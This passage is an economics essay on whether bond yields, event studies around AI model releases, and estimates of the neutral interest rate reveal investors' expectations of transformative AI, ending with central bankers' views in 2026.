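Informed investors could also save less and spend more, which would benefit them even if nobody else ever learned what they know. But it would take a very large number of them to affect the interest rate. People save between a quarter and a third of world output, or around $30 trillion a year. To reduce this by even 1%, ten million people would each have to spend an extra $30,000 a year.

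Trading can have a larger effect than spending, but $1.5 billion is still less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion of privately held Treasuries that *AGI and the EMH* counted.

Suppose investors with a tenth of all wealth accept Cotra's 63% chance of transformative AI within thirty years and think bonds will be worthless afterwards, while everyone else ignores AI. If all investors shared the first group's view, the 30-year yield would be 3.3 percentage points higher. If the bond's price were instead an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth, the yield would rise by only 0.2 points. If the first group owned half of all wealth, it would rise by 1.3 points.

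Halperin argues that investors with strong and well-founded beliefs can influence prices by more than their share of wealth, because they trade more and because a price depends on the people who are just willing to buy or sell. This is true as long as they can borrow enough. Their borrowing is probably limited for a bet that may take a decade to pay off and can bankrupt them before then, so long-term yields may stay too low for years. In the worst case, a forecaster can learn from the yield what ordinary savers in rich countries believe about AI, but very little about what experts believe.

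### Whether investors have thought about the question

The forecast assumes that investors have some view on transformative AI, which several readers of the January 2023 post doubted. One predicted that trading firms' internal messages would contain no discussion of how AI timelines affect interest rates. If investors haven't considered the question, bond yields can't reflect their forecast. Readers also pointed to early 2020, when share prices took weeks to react to signs of a pandemic that experts had warned about for decades.

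Markets do sometimes react to unfamiliar threats, however. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which share prices fell further for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. But that danger was widely reported, whereas in January 2023 few people in finance had heard of the link between AI and interest rates.

Halperin agreed in 2025 that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier, but said that the idea was spreading quickly. Even so, the average ten-year growth forecast of banks and consultancies had hardly changed. In March 2026, the Mercatus Center asked Halperin why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. Cowen, an economist, predicted in a newspaper column that AI will raise real rates for a considerable time, mainly because companies will want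 so much capital.

A forecaster can learn much more from bond yields if investors have studied when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that it will arrive within twenty years. Suppose also that when investors have studied the question, yields are low 90% of the time if AI is far off and 20% of the time if it is close. If the forecaster is sure that investors have studied the question, seeing low yields should cut the estimate to 18%. But if there is only a 25% chance that they have, and yields are otherwise low 90% of the time regardless of when AI arrives, the estimate should fall only to 45%.

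The numbers are invented, but they suggest that low yields in January 2023 were much weaker evidence about AI itself than about investors' beliefs. Even if AI caused a later rise in yields, the rise could come from investors starting to think about AI rather than from new evidence about when it will arrive.

### A chance of stagnation

Investors could also take fast growth seriously and still hold bonds as a precaution, in case the future turns out badly.

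Suppose investors see a 20% chance that transformative AI will make a 30-year bond's payment worthless, and otherwise expect consumption to grow by 1.8% a year. The table shows what probability of a bad outcome would cancel the effect on the yield.

| Bad outcome | Chance needed with θ = 1 | Chance needed with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth for thirty years | 28% | 10% |
| Consumption in thirty years is half of today's | 8% | 2% |

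If the bad outcome is more likely than this, the yield falls below the no-AI rate. Offsetting Cotra's 63% probability requires a much higher chance of a bad outcome. With θ = 1, it would take an 89% chance of stagnation, which is impossible because 63% and 89% add up to more than 100%, or a 26% chance that consumption halves. With θ = 2, it would take a 33% chance of stagnation or a 6% chance that consumption halves.

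People have always worried about stagnation, and the no-AI rate already reflects those worries, so only new pessimism could mask the effect of optimism about AI on bond yields. An ageing population or a slowdown in research could do this if investors had recently become more worried about it, but it would be quite a coincidence if their pessimism had grown just enough to offset their optimism about AI.

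A fear of AI itself is much more plausible, because it would grow along with hopes for AI. Investors might think that AI will either enrich the world or cause a lasting depression, a war or mass unemployment. The model with unequal savers that Marginal Revolution reported depends on such a fear. With θ = 2, even a 2% chance that AI will leave bondholders half as rich as today cancels a 20% chance that it will make their bonds worthless.

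### Weaker evidence or the opposite conclusion

Some objections only weaken the link between AI and yields. If the expectation of AI raises yields by less than the formula assumes, a given rise in yields implies a higher probability of AI than the formula suggests, and low yields are weaker evidence against AI. A forecaster can allow for this by adjusting the numbers. Objections that reverse the link are more serious, because yields could then fall as investors became more confident that AI was coming. The table sorts the objections by whether they weaken or reverse the link.

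| Objection | Assumption in doubt | Likely effect on the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Can weaken the inference** | | |
| People compare themselves with others | Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable | None at θ = 1 if they compare percentages; removes the effect of growth if they compare only dollar gaps |
| Households don't look ahead | People who will be rich save less now | Small if bond traders look ahead |
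| People facing extinction keep saving | People who may die save less now | Reduces the effect of extinction risk, by an unknown amount |
| The bet ties up money for too long | Informed investors can move the yield | Cuts a 3.3-point effect to 0.2 points if they own a tenth of all wealth |
| Investors haven't thought about AI | The yield contains a forecast | Can remove the whole effect; more likely in 2023 than in 2026 |
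| **Can reverse the inference** | | |
| New goods keep money valuable | Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable | Cuts a 2.3-point effect to 2.2 points if they cancel half of the fall in a dollar's value; lowers the yield if they cancel more than all of it |
| AI also raises the chance of stagnation or decline | Good outcomes outweigh bad ones | A 2–28% chance of a bad outcome cancels a 20% chance of transformative AI; a higher chance lowers the yield |
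| Savers who lose from AI can buy only safe assets | The people who buy bonds expect to get richer | Lowers the yield |

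## Testing the theory with bond prices around AI model releases

Nobody can observe what real yields would be without AI, so it is hard to infer investors' expectations about AI from the level of yields. Changes in yields are easier to interpret. If investors learn something about AI on a known date, and yields would otherwise have stayed the same for a few weeks, a systematic move in yields around such dates should show how investors reacted. Economists call this an *event study* and often use it to measure how markets respond to central bank announcements.

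In the standard case, news that transformative AI is closer than expected should raise long-term real yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields instead fell around major AI model releases, most clearly when forecasters came to expect transformative AI sooner.

### Safe bonds and release dates

A share price depends on the profits investors expect and on how much they value future money. If Nvidia's shares rise after a model release, a change in either could be the reason. A Treasury bond that pays $1,000 in 2055 pays the same amount whether or not AI succeeds. Unless investors start to doubt that the government will pay, a change in the bond's price reflects only how much they value money in 2055, which is what the Euler equation describes.

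The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper uses the release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers, and each of these labs had a model in its top ten in more than 60% of the snapshots that included the lab. The list of 31 models runs from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and gives 30 dates, because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day.

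News about a model doesn't all arrive on release day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Markets can also react late. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) notes that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the fall in Nvidia's shares that commentators attributed to it came a week later.

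Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure the change in yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after. They repeat the exercise with 15 days on each side.

### Windows that overlap

A long window includes leaks and slow reactions, but also everything else that moves bonds. Suppose the 10-year yield moves 7 basis points on a typical day, up or down at random. Over a window of 60 trading days, it will typically end about 54 basis points from where it started. Averaging over 30 separate windows would reduce this noise to about 10 basis points, roughly the size of the effect that Andrews and Farboodi report.

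Their windows also overlap. Thirty windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within a week. The windows around these three releases share 57 of their 61 days, so they are effectively one event.

To deal with the overlap, Andrews and Farboodi follow Björkegren in using a regression:

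change in yield on day t = sum over all releases of α(days since that release) + other news

A day that comes three days after one release and ten days before another counts towards both α(3) and α(−10). Summing the α values across the window gives the total effect of a release. This method works properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects of nearby releases add together. Andrews and Farboodi concede that it is imperfect, but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

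### Judging chance with thirty dates

The researchers use a *permutation test* to estimate how often yields would fall this much around dates unrelated to AI. They draw random dates, with as many in each calendar year as there were releases, and measure the change in yields around them, repeating this 5,000 times. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect, so a small p-value is evidence of an effect.

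But labs may not release models at random times. One lab might rush out a model after a rival's launch, which would bunch the dates. The *time-shift test* allows for this by keeping the real release dates and sliding the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight most recent dates.

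On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a release. A fall of that size raises the price of a single-payment 30-year bond by about 3%. For the 10-year TIPS yield, the permutation test gives a p-value of 1% with the shorter window and 8% with the longer one. The time-shift test gives p-values of 7% and 21%.

These figures are too favourable because Andrews and Farboodi test twelve series, covering seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS. If the results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one p-value fell below 5% by luck. Yields at different maturities move together, so the true risk is lower, but it still matters. To correct for this risk, they compare the largest change across all twelve series with the largest change around each set of random dates. The table shows the corrected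 p-values for all releases and for two groups of releases described below.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time-shift, 15 days each side | Time-shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 "faster" | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 "slower" | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

For all 30 releases together, only one of the four results passes the usual 5% threshold. Anyone who would have accepted a finding from either window should also double each test's smaller p-value, which gives about 8% for the permutation test and 16% for the time-shift test. So the evidence for an overall effect is suggestive at best.

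### Releases that changed forecasts

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so an average across all releases could hide a reaction in bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi sort the releases using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will exist. A single system must pass a demanding conversation test, do well on exams and control a robot to qualify. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases ("faster") and later around the time of 13 ("slower").

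Yields fell significantly only around the faster releases. A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when the second group has just 13 dates. For a more direct test, Andrews and Farboodi rank the releases by how much the forecast moved and by how much yields moved, then check whether the rankings agree. For the 10-year TIPS yield, the correlation between the rankings is 0.61 with the shorter window, and the corrected p-value across all maturities is 0.3%.

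This is the most persuasive result in the paper, since a general tendency for yields to drift down around releases wouldn't produce it. But with the longer window, the correlation is only 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 44%.

If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields didn't rise after the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't bad news. On a second Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. The slower releases may therefore also have been good news, but less so than the faster ones. However, the averages come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, because by autumn 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

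Another possible explanation is that the tests missed a modest rise after the slower releases, because there were so few dates and so much noise.

### How much investors' beliefs would have to change

To infer beliefs from the falls, Andrews and Farboodi use a model with a representative household and look at *forward yields*, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for future periods. For example, comparing a 10-year yield with a 20-year yield gives the rate an investor can lock in now for the second decade.

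In this model, a lower expected growth rate reduces all distant forward yields by the same amount. Greater uncertainty about growth reduces the most distant ones more, because an error in the growth rate compounds over time. Andrews and Farboodi find that distant forward yields fall by 0.098 percentage points per release, with almost no extra fall in the most distant ones. They conclude that uncertainty about growth doesn't explain the fall.

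That leaves the two readings mentioned earlier. Either the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points or, with θ = 2, expected yearly growth fell by 0.049 points. A lower probability of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the price changes, because it would affect ordinary Treasuries and TIPS equally, but the price of long-dated ordinary Treasuries rose relative to TIPS. Investors may also have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

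Each of these changes is small, but together the 30 releases would have lowered expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points. Investors who started out expecting 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%, unless other news had raised their expectations.

The yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so without such offsetting news it must have started at 2.93% or higher. The model applies this probability from ten years ahead onwards. At the end of 2022, a probability of 2.93% would have added about two percentage points to the 30-year real yield, which was only 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find the magnitudes surprisingly large and treat them as a reason to consider other models.

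### What changed since the first version

Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the paper, covered only 2023 and 2024, included DeepSeek, and took simple averages over 15 events. Yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. The model estimated that each release lowered the probability of an extreme outcome by 0.132 points, or growth by 0.066 points with θ = 2. The September 2025 version emphasised the median change, and the estimated drops rose to 0.208 and 0.104 points. The estimates are sensitive to method, though part of the difference from the 2026 version may come from the bonds used. The first version relied on ordinary Treasuries of up to ten years, and the latest uses TIPS of up to twenty.

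The first version also checked whether yields moved more than usual, up or down, around a release, as they should if investors learn more about AI than usual at those times. The authors expected larger moves, but the moves were of ordinary size and tended to be downward, which is odd if each release taught investors a lot about the future of the economy.

Andrews and Farboodi originally concluded that releases might have made investors more pessimistic about growth. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the reason was unclear. The 2026 version adds several explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth, but it does not choose between them.

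More than half of the 30 dates are in 2025, after the first version's data ended, so they offer a fairly good test of the original finding. Yields also fell around the faster releases that year, although the estimate is imprecise because there are so few dates. A drawback of adding 2025 is that some of that year's tariff announcements and other changes in American economic policy fall inside the windows. Andrews and Farboodi had at first left the year out because of these changes.

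### Leaks and other news

Yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and in Björkegren's data they stop moving once the model is out. Leaks could explain this timing if traders hear about a model's abilities from early testers. But according to Halperin, very few people in finance were thinking about transformative AI in 2023. It is hard to believe that bond traders reacted to rumours two weeks early and then barely responded when everyone could try the model.

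Other events could also have moved yields around the release dates. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, and investors rushed into safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi re-ran their analysis leaving out each date in turn, then every possible set of two or three dates. Yields still fell around the faster releases, though leaving out some sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant.

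They also controlled for surprises in economic data, expected stock-market volatility and the mood of economic news. Separately, they drew their random dates only from days with scheduled events, such as central bank meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. In both checks, the falls around faster releases remained significant for long-dated bonds. A single coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain the falls, but the checks can't rule out several smaller ones.

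Share prices provide little evidence that the releases were major news. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually around the faster or slower releases, apart from brief periods early in the windows. But shares are much more volatile than bonds, so even a change of several per cent could go undetected in a sample this small.

### Open and closed models

The four labs in the main sample mostly sell access to *closed* models, which customers can use but not download. Other labs release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones, including Meta's Llama models and several from the Chinese lab Alibaba.

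Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models but rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The difference is statistically significant (p below 1%), although the evidence for the rise alone is weaker (p between 4% and 8%). Yields on 30-year TIPS fell by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

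This is a serious problem for interpreting the falls in yields as investors' judgment of AI progress. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if investors were only updating their beliefs about how fast AI is improving, good models of both kinds should move yields in the same direction.

Björkegren offers several possible reasons why open and closed releases might have different effects. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may need to borrow to do so. Investors may also expect the gains from closed models to go to a few large companies. In the standard model, the result would mean that open releases raise expected growth or the chance of an extreme outcome, while closed releases lower them. Critics of open models worry that users can remove the safeguards, but it is less clear why a new closed model would make anyone feel safer.

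Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. This seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but the comparison mixed open and closed models, whose effects may cancel out. Among closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more when forecasts moved closer, although the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

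### Measuring over three days

Christensen and Rudebusch use a window that runs only from the day before each release to the day after. They think that windows of several weeks let in too much unrelated news, and that investors with money at stake have good reason to work out quickly what a release means. Their sample has 26 release dates up to September 2025. They also moved the date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, the date in Google's change log, because a three-day window around the January date would have missed the release by weeks.

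The 10-year Treasury yield fell by 1.32 basis points a day inside these windows. That adds up to about one percentage point over all 75 window days, or just under 4 basis points per release. Some of the fall that Andrews and Farboodi found therefore occurs close to the release, which makes pure coincidence less likely. But this evidence isn't fully independent of theirs, because it uses nearly the same dates and bonds.

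Christensen and Rudebusch then used their four statistical models to remove the premiums from yields and estimate r*, the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Each of the four estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points across the AI windows, even though by September 2025 they were roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points above their low points of 2020 and 2021. Three of the four falls are significant at the 10% level, and one of those is also significant at the 5% level.

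The real forward yield for the same five years fell by about 63 basis points in the same windows, but the fall isn't statistically significant. If the fall is taken at face value, lower expected interest rates account for a third to just over half of it, and lower premiums for the rest.

It is unclear why investors would expect lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch mention that Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation. If investors agree, they may expect the central bank to keep rates lower for longer. People may also be saving more because they are less certain about the future, but Andrews and Farboodi's evidence from forward yields counts against this. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for any of these explanations in broader data, such as saving rates and surveys of expected inflation.

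### Whether AI makes government debt safer

All of this assumes that Treasury bonds are safe. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors no longer see them that way, and that they now pay less for the safety of Treasuries and sell them on bad news about the government's finances. If so, good news about growth could lower yields by making the government's promise to repay more credible.

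Lustig develops this idea with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post from April 2026. The government repays its debt out of future *primary surpluses*, the amounts by which tax revenue exceeds non-interest spending. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue grows slightly faster still, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. By the official budget forecasters' rules of thumb, spending changes by only about eight cents for every dollar change in revenue.

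In their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the market value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower nominal yields by around 70 basis points. The yield figure is only approximate, since the post gives it as 101 basis points elsewhere. In the releases they examined, the 10-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days. At 70 basis points for each 0.1 points of growth, this would mean about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, or 0.2 points over their 17 releases, which is much easier to believe than a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth.

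Consumption smoothing reduces this effect. The calculation accounts for that by assuming that real interest rates rise roughly one for one with growth, as the Euler equation predicts when θ = 1. If rates didn't rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, so smoothing removes about half of it at θ = 1. By simple extrapolation, smoothing would remove nearly all of the gain at θ = 2. Congress could also give the money away. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the late-1990s surpluses within a couple of years.

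Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against the idea that AI made American government debt safer. A *credit default swap* is insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. If AI made the debt safer, this insurance should become cheaper around faster releases, but its price mostly moved as it did around random dates. If Treasuries became safer and corporate bonds didn't, the gap between their yields should also widen around faster releases, but it widened around slower ones.

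Neither test is decisive. Good news about AI might also make companies safer, which would hide a change in the gap. Default swaps cover a failure to pay over five years, and a government can let inflation erode its debts without triggering them. Kung, Lustig and Paron, however, expect yields to fall through lower inflation, a smaller term premium and a greater willingness to pay for the convenience of holding Treasuries.

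Safer debt could account for part of the fall in yields, but probably not all of it. Christensen and Rudebusch note that safer debt would lower the premiums in bond yields without changing r*, yet estimated r* fell as well.

### What the falls say about investors' beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI appears to move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with it. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Even if the releases did cause the falls, investors would only need to expect a modest effect on growth, inflation or the government's budget to produce a change of 10 basis points, not 30% growth or extinction. The falls are better evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy than that they expect AI to transform it.

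An event study also measures only reactions to surprises. Investors who were already certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2035 wouldn't react to a release that confirmed it, and neither would investors who had never considered the idea. Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus to judge what counted as a surprise, but bond traders may have different expectations from its forecasters, so a model could bring Metaculus forecasts forward and still disappoint traders.

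The biggest gap is that a fall in yields after good AI news can have opposite explanations. In the standard case, it means investors expect less growth or less danger. In the models where worried workers or rich capitalists do most of the saving, it can mean they expect more growth. Andrews and Farboodi mention that companies unsure how a new technology will turn out may also postpone investments they can't reverse, which reduces the demand for funds even when the long-run outlook has improved.

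Bond prices alone can't separate these explanations. It would help to ask the same bond investors about growth, inflation and their own future income before and after a major release. If yields fell while they raised their growth forecasts, that would be strong evidence against the standard case. If they lowered their forecasts, we would still need to find out why a better AI model had made them more pessimistic.

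## Telling whether AI caused a rise in real rates

An event study covers only the days or weeks around each model release, whereas real rates have risen over several years. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, many estimates of r* for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after falling for decades. AI might have caused some of this rise, but so might government borrowing, the fight against inflation or a change in how investors regard safe bonds.

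### How economists estimate r*

The simplest way to estimate r*, the real rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed, is to ask forecasters what short-term interest rate and inflation they expect in about five years, and subtract expected inflation from the expected rate. In the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters, this difference fell by just over two percentage points before the pandemic and then rose by one point between 2020 and 2025. Federal Reserve policymakers' long-run projections have also risen.

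Another method infers r* from how the economy behaves. Suppose a central bank believes that r* is 0.5% and sets a real rate of 1.5% to slow the economy. If r* is really 3%, that rate will speed the economy up instead, and inflation will be higher than the bank expected. Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues (2025) discuss this example with the economist Lukasz Rachel in *Is the neutral rate of interest going to start climbing*. Rachel points out that energy prices, trade disputes and political events also move inflation, and economists struggle to separate their effects from those of a wrong estimate of r*.

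The four statistical models that use bond prices also show a rise in r*, but their estimates differ from one another by about as much as r* has risen. We can therefore be more confident that r* rose than about its current level.

A fourth approach is to build a model of saving and borrowing and calculate the interest rate that balances them. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) does this for the advanced economies as a single bloc. In the model, r* falls from about 5% in 1970 to 0.6% in 2025, with a plausible range of 0% to 1.2%. The estimate depends heavily on what people in the model expect. If they had foreseen every change since 1970, r* would now be 1.2%.

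Economists also use "natural rate" to mean different things. Melina and Villa (2025), in *From Servers to Rates*, estimate that the US natural rate was −5.2% in 2020 and 2.3% in 2023. Their estimate rose 7.5 percentage points, compared with a change of about one point in the other estimates, because their version of the rate moves with temporary shocks. A forecaster who takes a starting value from one study and a final value from another could mistake a difference in definitions for a huge rise in the rate.

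### Looking at investment as well as the interest rate

Total investment helps show why real interest rates have gone up, because it rises if firms want more capital and falls if households want to save less.

Suppose an economy saves and invests 20% of GDP at a real rate of 1%. Each percentage-point rise in the real rate leads households to save an extra 1% of GDP and firms to invest 1% of GDP less. The table shows what happens when their plans change.

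| What changes | Real rate | Total investment (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 20% |
| Firms want to invest 2% of GDP more | 2% | 21% |
| Households want to save 2% of GDP less | 2% | 19% |
| Firms want to invest 1% more and households want to save 1% less | 2% | 20% |
| Firms want to invest 2% more, but saving doesn't respond to the interest rate | 3% | 20% |

The test works well when investment clearly rises or falls. If investment stays flat while rates rise, either of the last two rows could explain this. The saving rate doesn't distinguish them, because saving has to equal investment and is 20% of GDP in both. The last row applies, for example, when θ = 1 and households have no other income, because they then save the same amount at any interest rate.

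The test also gives the same result whether households save less or the government borrows more. If the government borrows an extra 2% of GDP, firms are left with less to borrow. A central bank that raises rates to fight inflation produces the same combination of higher rates and lower investment, at least for a while.

### Data centres and housing in 2026

We can apply this test using the Minneapolis Fed's August 2026 figures. The five largest investors in data centres will soon account for about 20% of all private investment in the United States, yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP, unlike in the investment booms of the 1990s and 2010s. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, would expect a country with such a good opportunity to invest more, but says "we have not done that in the aggregate".

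The United States therefore resembles the last two rows of the table. The boom in compute has continued despite higher rates, while housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have declined. On these figures, compute is crowding out other investment more than the reverse.

If AI spending rose from $200 billion to $1 trillion while total investment stayed at $5.5 trillion, other investment would fall by 15%, from $5.3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The actual fall should be smaller, because total investment grows with the economy and the five companies also build data centres abroad.

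It is less clear how much of the fall in housing investment AI has caused, because the Federal Reserve is also keeping interest rates high to fight inflation. If the Fed's policy is the main cause, data centres have partly replaced the lost housing investment, and AI has kept real rates from falling instead of pushing them up. The difference would become visible if the Fed cut rates. The Minneapolis Fed expects that if housing recovered while AI investment kept growing, total investment would jump and put much more upward pressure on rates.

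Consumption also matters, because the Euler equation links the interest rate to consumption growth. Cristina Arellano, also of the Minneapolis Fed, notes that technology makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption. If the technology sector grew by an extra 10%, output would rise by 1.5% but consumption by only about 0.7%. With θ = 1, the rise in consumption is the better guide to the interest rate, so a boom in data centres raises r* by less than its effect on GDP suggests.

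Some households seem to be spending more because of AI. The Minneapolis Fed lists consumption by people whose wealth has risen among the forces heating up the economy. This resembles the consumption smoothing in the theory, because a rise in share prices lets shareholders spend some of AI's expected profits before companies earn them. But this spending depends on owning shares and doesn't show that the average household expects a higher income.

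### How much AI could raise r*

Rachel's main forecast leaves AI out. In a separate scenario that includes it, productivity grows 0.75 percentage points a year faster for ten years and 0.25 points faster after that. Companies' markups over cost also rise by two percentage points, and workers' share of income falls by up to 1.1 points. Together, these changes make r* about one point higher than it would otherwise be, although the effect takes several years to build up.

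Most of the rise in r* comes from faster growth. In the interview with Eberly and colleagues, Rachel says that each extra point of growth raises r* by about 1.5 points, so an extra 0.75 points would add about 1.1 points. In this model, faster growth gives firms more reason to invest and households less reason to save, so total investment could rise, fall or stay flat.

American productivity has been growing by about 2.5% a year, compared with 1.1% before the pandemic, according to the Chicago Fed. If everyone expected those extra 1.4 points to last, the same rule of thumb implies that r* should have risen by about 2.1 points, twice as much as the estimates show. The simplest explanation is that most people don't expect the faster growth to last. Halperin observed in 2025 that banks and consultancies had hardly changed their ten-year growth forecasts, which supports this.

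The scenario leaves out inequality, which may have lowered r* by about a percentage point over the past thirty years, according to studies that Rachel cites. If AI shifts more income to people who save a lot, as in Caballero's model, r* would rise by less than the scenario suggests. Rachel also mentions that uncertainty about AI could lead people to save more as a precaution.

Melina and Villa study AI investment by itself, without any wider boost to productivity. They fit a model of the American economy to data from 1980 to mid-2024, treating computers, communications equipment and software as a separate kind of capital. In the model, they then make it easier to turn spending on these goods into usable capital, so firms buy more of them.

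The natural rate falls at first. Households consume slightly less to earn better returns on investment, and spending on other kinds of capital falls as resources move into computing. Consumption and this other spending later recover, and the natural rate ends up above normal. This is consistent with the Euler equation, because consumption grows unusually slowly while investment is rising and unusually fast once the new equipment is in use.

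In their scenarios, investment in computing equipment and software rises from a little over 4% of GDP in 2024 to either 4.3% or 5.0% in 2029. The table shows the average effect on the natural rate over those five years.

| How computing capital and workers combine | Investment reaches 4.3% of GDP | Investment reaches 5.0% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computers replace workers about as easily as in the past | +0.01 points | +0.02 points |
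| Computers need workers alongside them | +0.37 points | +0.73 points |
| Computers replace workers easily | −0.02 points | −0.03 points |

If computers need workers, firms hire more people as they buy equipment. Wages and consumption then rise, and so does the natural rate. If computers can easily replace workers, wages grow less and households have less to spend.

Another reason the numbers in the middle row are large is that Melina and Villa make investment follow the same path in every row. Firms that need a worker for each new computer wouldn't normally buy so many, so the model needs a much bigger improvement in the technology to produce the same investment. When Melina and Villa instead give every version of the economy the same improvement, the natural rate hardly moves if computers need workers.

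Even the higher scenario now looks modest. In it, yearly investment rises by less than 1% of GDP over five years, while spending by the five largest data-centre investors is on course to rise by about $800 billion in three years, or more than 2% of American GDP. Some of that spending is abroad or on buildings, both of which the scenario excludes. But if computers replace workers as easily as they did in the past, even several times the scenario's increase in investment would raise the natural rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

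The two studies suggest that buying chips by itself does little to r*. The large effects come from faster growth in people's incomes, or from the expectation of that growth.

### What central bankers think

Central bankers disagree about whether interest rates should be higher or lower because of AI. Barr expects AI to raise r* by increasing investment and reducing saving, and he has already raised his long-run estimate modestly because of higher productivity.

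Stephen Miran, while a Federal Reserve governor, and Kevin Warsh, before becoming its chair, argued the opposite. They said AI cuts costs and lets the economy produce much more without overheating, so the central bank can keep rates lower for some time. Warsh called the technology "structurally disinflationary". In February 2026, as the nominee for chair, he was still arguing that a surge in productivity would allow rapid growth without inflation, according to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026). The head of the St. Louis Fed is also optimistic about productivity but more cautious about rates. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* treats the idea that AI will let central banks cut rates as still a theory.

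Both sides expect AI to raise productivity, but they differ mainly over whether spending or production will rise first. If the gains are a surprise, production rises before spending, inflation falls, and the central bank can cut rates. If firms and households expect the gains, they start spending before the extra goods exist, and rates have to rise. In the Chicago Fed's two simulations, for example, growth moved the natural rate only when households expected it.

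By October 2026, Warsh had moved towards the second view. At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, Warsh said central banks should treat AI investment as a shock that clearly affects demand before supply. *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the Reuters report of these remarks. Warsh may not have given up the earlier argument, because AI could still lower inflation once the investment pays off. But the Federal Reserve had raised rates the month before the meetings, and investors expected another rise in December.

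Other officials at the meetings also thought AI was raising the cost of borrowing. Martins Kazaks, of the European Central Bank's governing council, said AI investment was one of the main reasons for a worldwide competition for funds. The Bank of Japan listed AI-related demand among its reasons for a recent rate rise. Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African Reserve Bank, was sure that the neutral rate (another name for r*) had gone up but couldn't say by how much. Huw Pill, chief economist of the Bank of England, expected rates to be slightly higher on average.

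At the Bangkok meetings, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said that a surge of AI investment was offsetting the drag from energy shocks, and she urged central banks to keep policy tight where inflation persisted (Xinhua, *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom at Bangkok*, 2026). On 3 December, she said that AI was raising both growth and inflation for now, but that its later effect on prices was still unclear. She also asked whether demand based on expected future growth would arrive before the growth itself (葛, *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？*, 2026).

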